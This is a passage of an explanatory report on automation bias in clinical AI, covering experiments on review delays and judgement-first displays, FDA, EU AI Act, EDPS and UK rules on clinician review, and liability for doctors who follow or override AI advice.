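| Timed wait, pooled with two other forcing designs | Laypeople; advice shown at once | Correct choices rose from 8% to 27% | Correct choices fell by about 5 points (estimate) | 30 seconds per case for the wait |
| Judgement-first display | Veterinary radiologists; advice shown from the start | Followed 34%, not 38% | Followed 94%, not 96% | No clear difference |
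| Accuracy reminder and traffic light | Physicians; advice alone | Not reported separately (overall score up 7.6 points) | Not reported separately | Not reported |
| Responsibility reminder at disagreement | Physicians; judgement-first display alone | Not reported separately (overall accuracy up 12.5 points) | Not reported separately | Not measured |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists; diagnosis alone | Followed 30%, compared with 25–31% | Followed 91–94%, compared with 81–90% | Not reported; about 30 seconds of extra reading (estimate) |
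| Written explanation of a skin image | Laypeople; prediction alone | Accuracy fell by 21 points, not 15 | Accuracy rose by 13 points, not 9 | Not reported |
| Withholding wrong predictions | Clinicians; showing them | Accuracy was 55%, not 50% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pause when trust is high | Laypeople; no pause | Over-reliance fell | No improvement | 10 seconds per paused case |
| Pause when AI confidence is low | Not tested | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

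## What regulators ask of clinical review

Regulators generally expect a clinician to review AI advice before acting on it, but the main recent American and European texts do not specify how long the review should take. At most, they suggest an order for the human and machine judgments. The FDA approved early mammography software for use after the radiologist's own reading, and the European Data Protection Supervisor has suggested recording a person's decision before showing the machine's. Another law or technical standard may prescribe a delay, and at least one private compliance guide does.

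### The American test

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, explains which software for clinicians the agency does not regulate as a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria that Congress set in 2016. It can't analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a blood test result. It must offer recommendations without replacing the clinician's judgement. Clinicians must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

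For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software. It also recommends that the output include the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data.

Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the FDA considers a clinician "unlikely to have sufficient time" to check the reasoning behind the advice. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, which the evidence partly supports. In Rosbach's study, pathology experts relied somewhat more on the AI during a countdown, but they did not switch from right to wrong answers more often.

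The FDA's examples show roughly where it draws the line. It does not intend to enforce device rules on software in the middle column, as long as only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other criteria.

| Task | Device rules not enforced | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting cardiovascular events | At some point in the future | Within the next 24 hours |
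| Choosing care for back pain | Chronic pain | Acute pain from an injury |
| Predicting death after a lung transplant | Within 90 days or a year, for planning | During the operation or hospital stay, to guide immediate care |
| Treating infection | Suggesting an antibiotic | Raising an alarm about sepsis |

The last pair is hard to separate in practice, because a patient with sepsis also needs an antibiotic urgently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

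If software fails the test, the FDA oversees it as a device rather than banning it. The FDA already treats AI that reads images this way, however urgent the case. Adding a delay would not help a sepsis alarm pass the test, since the patient would be just as ill and the clinician would have less time left.

The test also covers only whether clinicians are able to check the advice, not whether they do so. The medical students in Lyell's study had a drug reference and no time limit, but many still missed the error. Developers could find out whether clinicians catch mistakes by planting wrong advice in usability tests. In its non-binding guidance, the FDA says only that some developers may need to run such tests. The third criterion also favours software that offers several options over software that gives a single answer. This may not reduce over-reliance, because the radiologists in Spitzer's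 study followed wrong advice far more often when it came with a ranked list.

### European rules and reviewers' time

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the act names. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the article generally requires two people to confirm each match separately. It prescribes no comparable procedure for medicine.

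Being aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. Lyell's students knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and Sherbino and colleagues tested a seminar on biases and found no clear effect. A company might comply with Article 14 by setting a minimum review time, but it could also choose to show a confidence score or improve training.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law postponed the rules on high-risk AI, and took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the law firm CMS both give 2 August 2028 as the new date the rules will apply to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date is 2 December 2027.

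The duty could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a pending proposal to make medical device law the main framework for these products, which might change how Article 14 applies to them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, so its advice doesn't bind hospitals. However, it covers review time in more detail. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) advises organisations to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time", which depends on the task. For example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

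The same report suggests that, for tasks that aren't urgent, reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the system's, to help detect automation bias. Detecting the bias is a more realistic aim than correcting it, because the experiments on displays that ask for a judgement first had mixed results. The EDPS also wants auditors to check whether this order works better than showing the system's output from the start.

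In May 2026, the EDPS followed up with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a list of questions that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. It covers whether reviewers have realistic timeframes, a maximum workload per shift and no other duties while they review. It also includes "cool-down" periods, which are breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, not a delay on each decision.

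A workload limit probably reduces time pressure more than a forced delay does. A radiologist with four hours to read 100 scans has an average of 144 seconds for each. A 30-second minimum does not raise that average, but cutting the list to 80 scans raises it to 180 seconds. The hospital would then have to pay someone else to read the other 20, which may be why a delay looks cheaper.

### The UK commission

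The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted all of them in October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, had set up the commission a year earlier.

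The press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes staged authorisation, in which hospitals first use a new AI model under close supervision, and monitoring throughout the model's working life, but doesn't mention a minimum review time. The commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people actually use a product, during design and testing. The safety investigator HSSIB welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026).

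Delays would fit naturally in the human factors advice. The MHRA could ask manufacturers to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, with and without the proposed safeguard. The supervised stage would then show whether the results hold for real patients.

The commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out which risks each side controls, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. This is meant to avoid leaving frontline staff responsible for everything that happens after a hospital starts using the software.

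### A guide that prescribes 15 to 60 seconds

One guide to help companies comply with Article 14 is much more specific than the article itself. It recommends a minimum review time of 15 to 60 seconds, depending on the complexity of the case, for all high-risk AI, from credit decisions to patient care. The guide lists this among four countermeasures to automation bias that it says are supported by evidence, but it cites no study for the range. It also advises companies to investigate reviewers who consistently take less than 60 seconds, because it considers them unlikely to be reviewing properly.

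That threshold would flag some good clinicians. In Taib's study, experienced breast-screening readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no AI marks. The guide allows for shorter times on simple cases and for experts who work quickly, but time is still a poor measure of quality. Residents in Norman's and Staal's studies spent longer on the cases they got wrong.

The closest evidence for a minimum review time is indirect. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a pause on laypeople, and the lock in Green's study prompted clinicians to check the patient's identity rather than a diagnosis.

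The guide's version might also push clinicians towards the wrong choice. It describes a lock on accepting the AI's advice but doesn't mention one on rejecting it. If rejection is immediate, a clinician in a hurry can avoid the wait by overruling the AI, which will usually be a mistake if the AI is right nine times out of ten. Locking both buttons would remove this incentive.

A more promising countermeasure among the guide's four is to mix in cases with known answers and record whether reviewers accept the system's mistakes, which measures over-reliance directly. The EDPS report describes a similar method in X-ray security screening, where software adds fictional threats to the images and tells screeners whether they caught them. A hospital that used fictional cases would have to make sure they did not lead to real treatment.

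To justify a figure such as 30 seconds, researchers would need to randomly assign clinicians to different minimum review times, including no minimum, while they used a real AI tool on a realistic mix of cases. They would need to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, and measure the effect on the whole shift as well as on each case. The trial should last months, because clinicians may learn to let the time pass without reviewing the case.

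Such a trial would have to be large, mainly to rule out harm. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, clinicians with no delay followed 60% of wrong advice and 95% of right advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, a trial needs about 95 decisions with wrong advice in each group. But if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a drop of only 2.2 points in how often clinicians follow right advice would cancel the gain. Detecting that drop takes about 1,850 decisions with right advice in each group, and more if the same clinicians make many of them. A study large enough to show that a delay reduces over-reliance could therefore easily be too small to detect net harm.

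### Whether review shifts the blame to doctors

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, May 2026) argues that clinician review moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, a specialist judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary and harmful care. To override it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. The article argues that busy clinicians can't be expected to care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of systems whose workings they can't see.

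The evidence on wrong advice supports the second half of this argument. Clinicians miss enough of the AI's errors that a developer shouldn't count on them as the last safeguard. A forced delay would not change that, and it might strengthen a developer's claim that the doctor had time to notice the mistake. Making doctors feel more responsible may not help either, since telling physicians they were fully responsible did not change their accuracy in Liu and Wu's trial.

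Hospitals still have reasons to keep clinician review. In Cabitza's ECG experiment, doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first still corrected many of its errors. Clinicians can also know things that the software doesn't, such as that a patient with suspected sepsis has a dialysis catheter. Patients want review too. The UK commission heard from more than 12,000 people and found broad support for AI in healthcare if several conditions were met, including meaningful human oversight.

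Review should be one safeguard among several, as the EDPS checklist says. The checklist adds that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm shouldn't go into use until its makers have fixed it.

Fear of being sued may also affect how clinicians review. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time. In another, about a missed lung cancer, they did so 78.7% of the time. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but Bettelheim gives no figures for this. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

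The AI was right in both cases, so the cases don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm. In real life, though, a patient whose doctor correctly ignored a false alarm has little reason to sue, so doctors may feel more legal pressure to accept an AI's flags than to question them. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

A judgement-first display could add to this pressure because the record would show that the radiologist ruled out a bleed, saw the AI's warning and kept the original answer. But Bernstein's group also found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' legal risk, so a documented second look might protect the radiologist. A minimum review time would show only that the image was on the screen for 30 seconds.

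Doctors' organisations want the law to change. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that the doctors' defence body Medical Protection welcomed the UK commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink".

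The American association also wants developers to disclose how well their products perform. This would be useful even without a change in liability, because jurors could learn how often the AI raises false alarms, and a hospital could estimate whether the AI's advice is wrong often enough to make a delay worthwhile.
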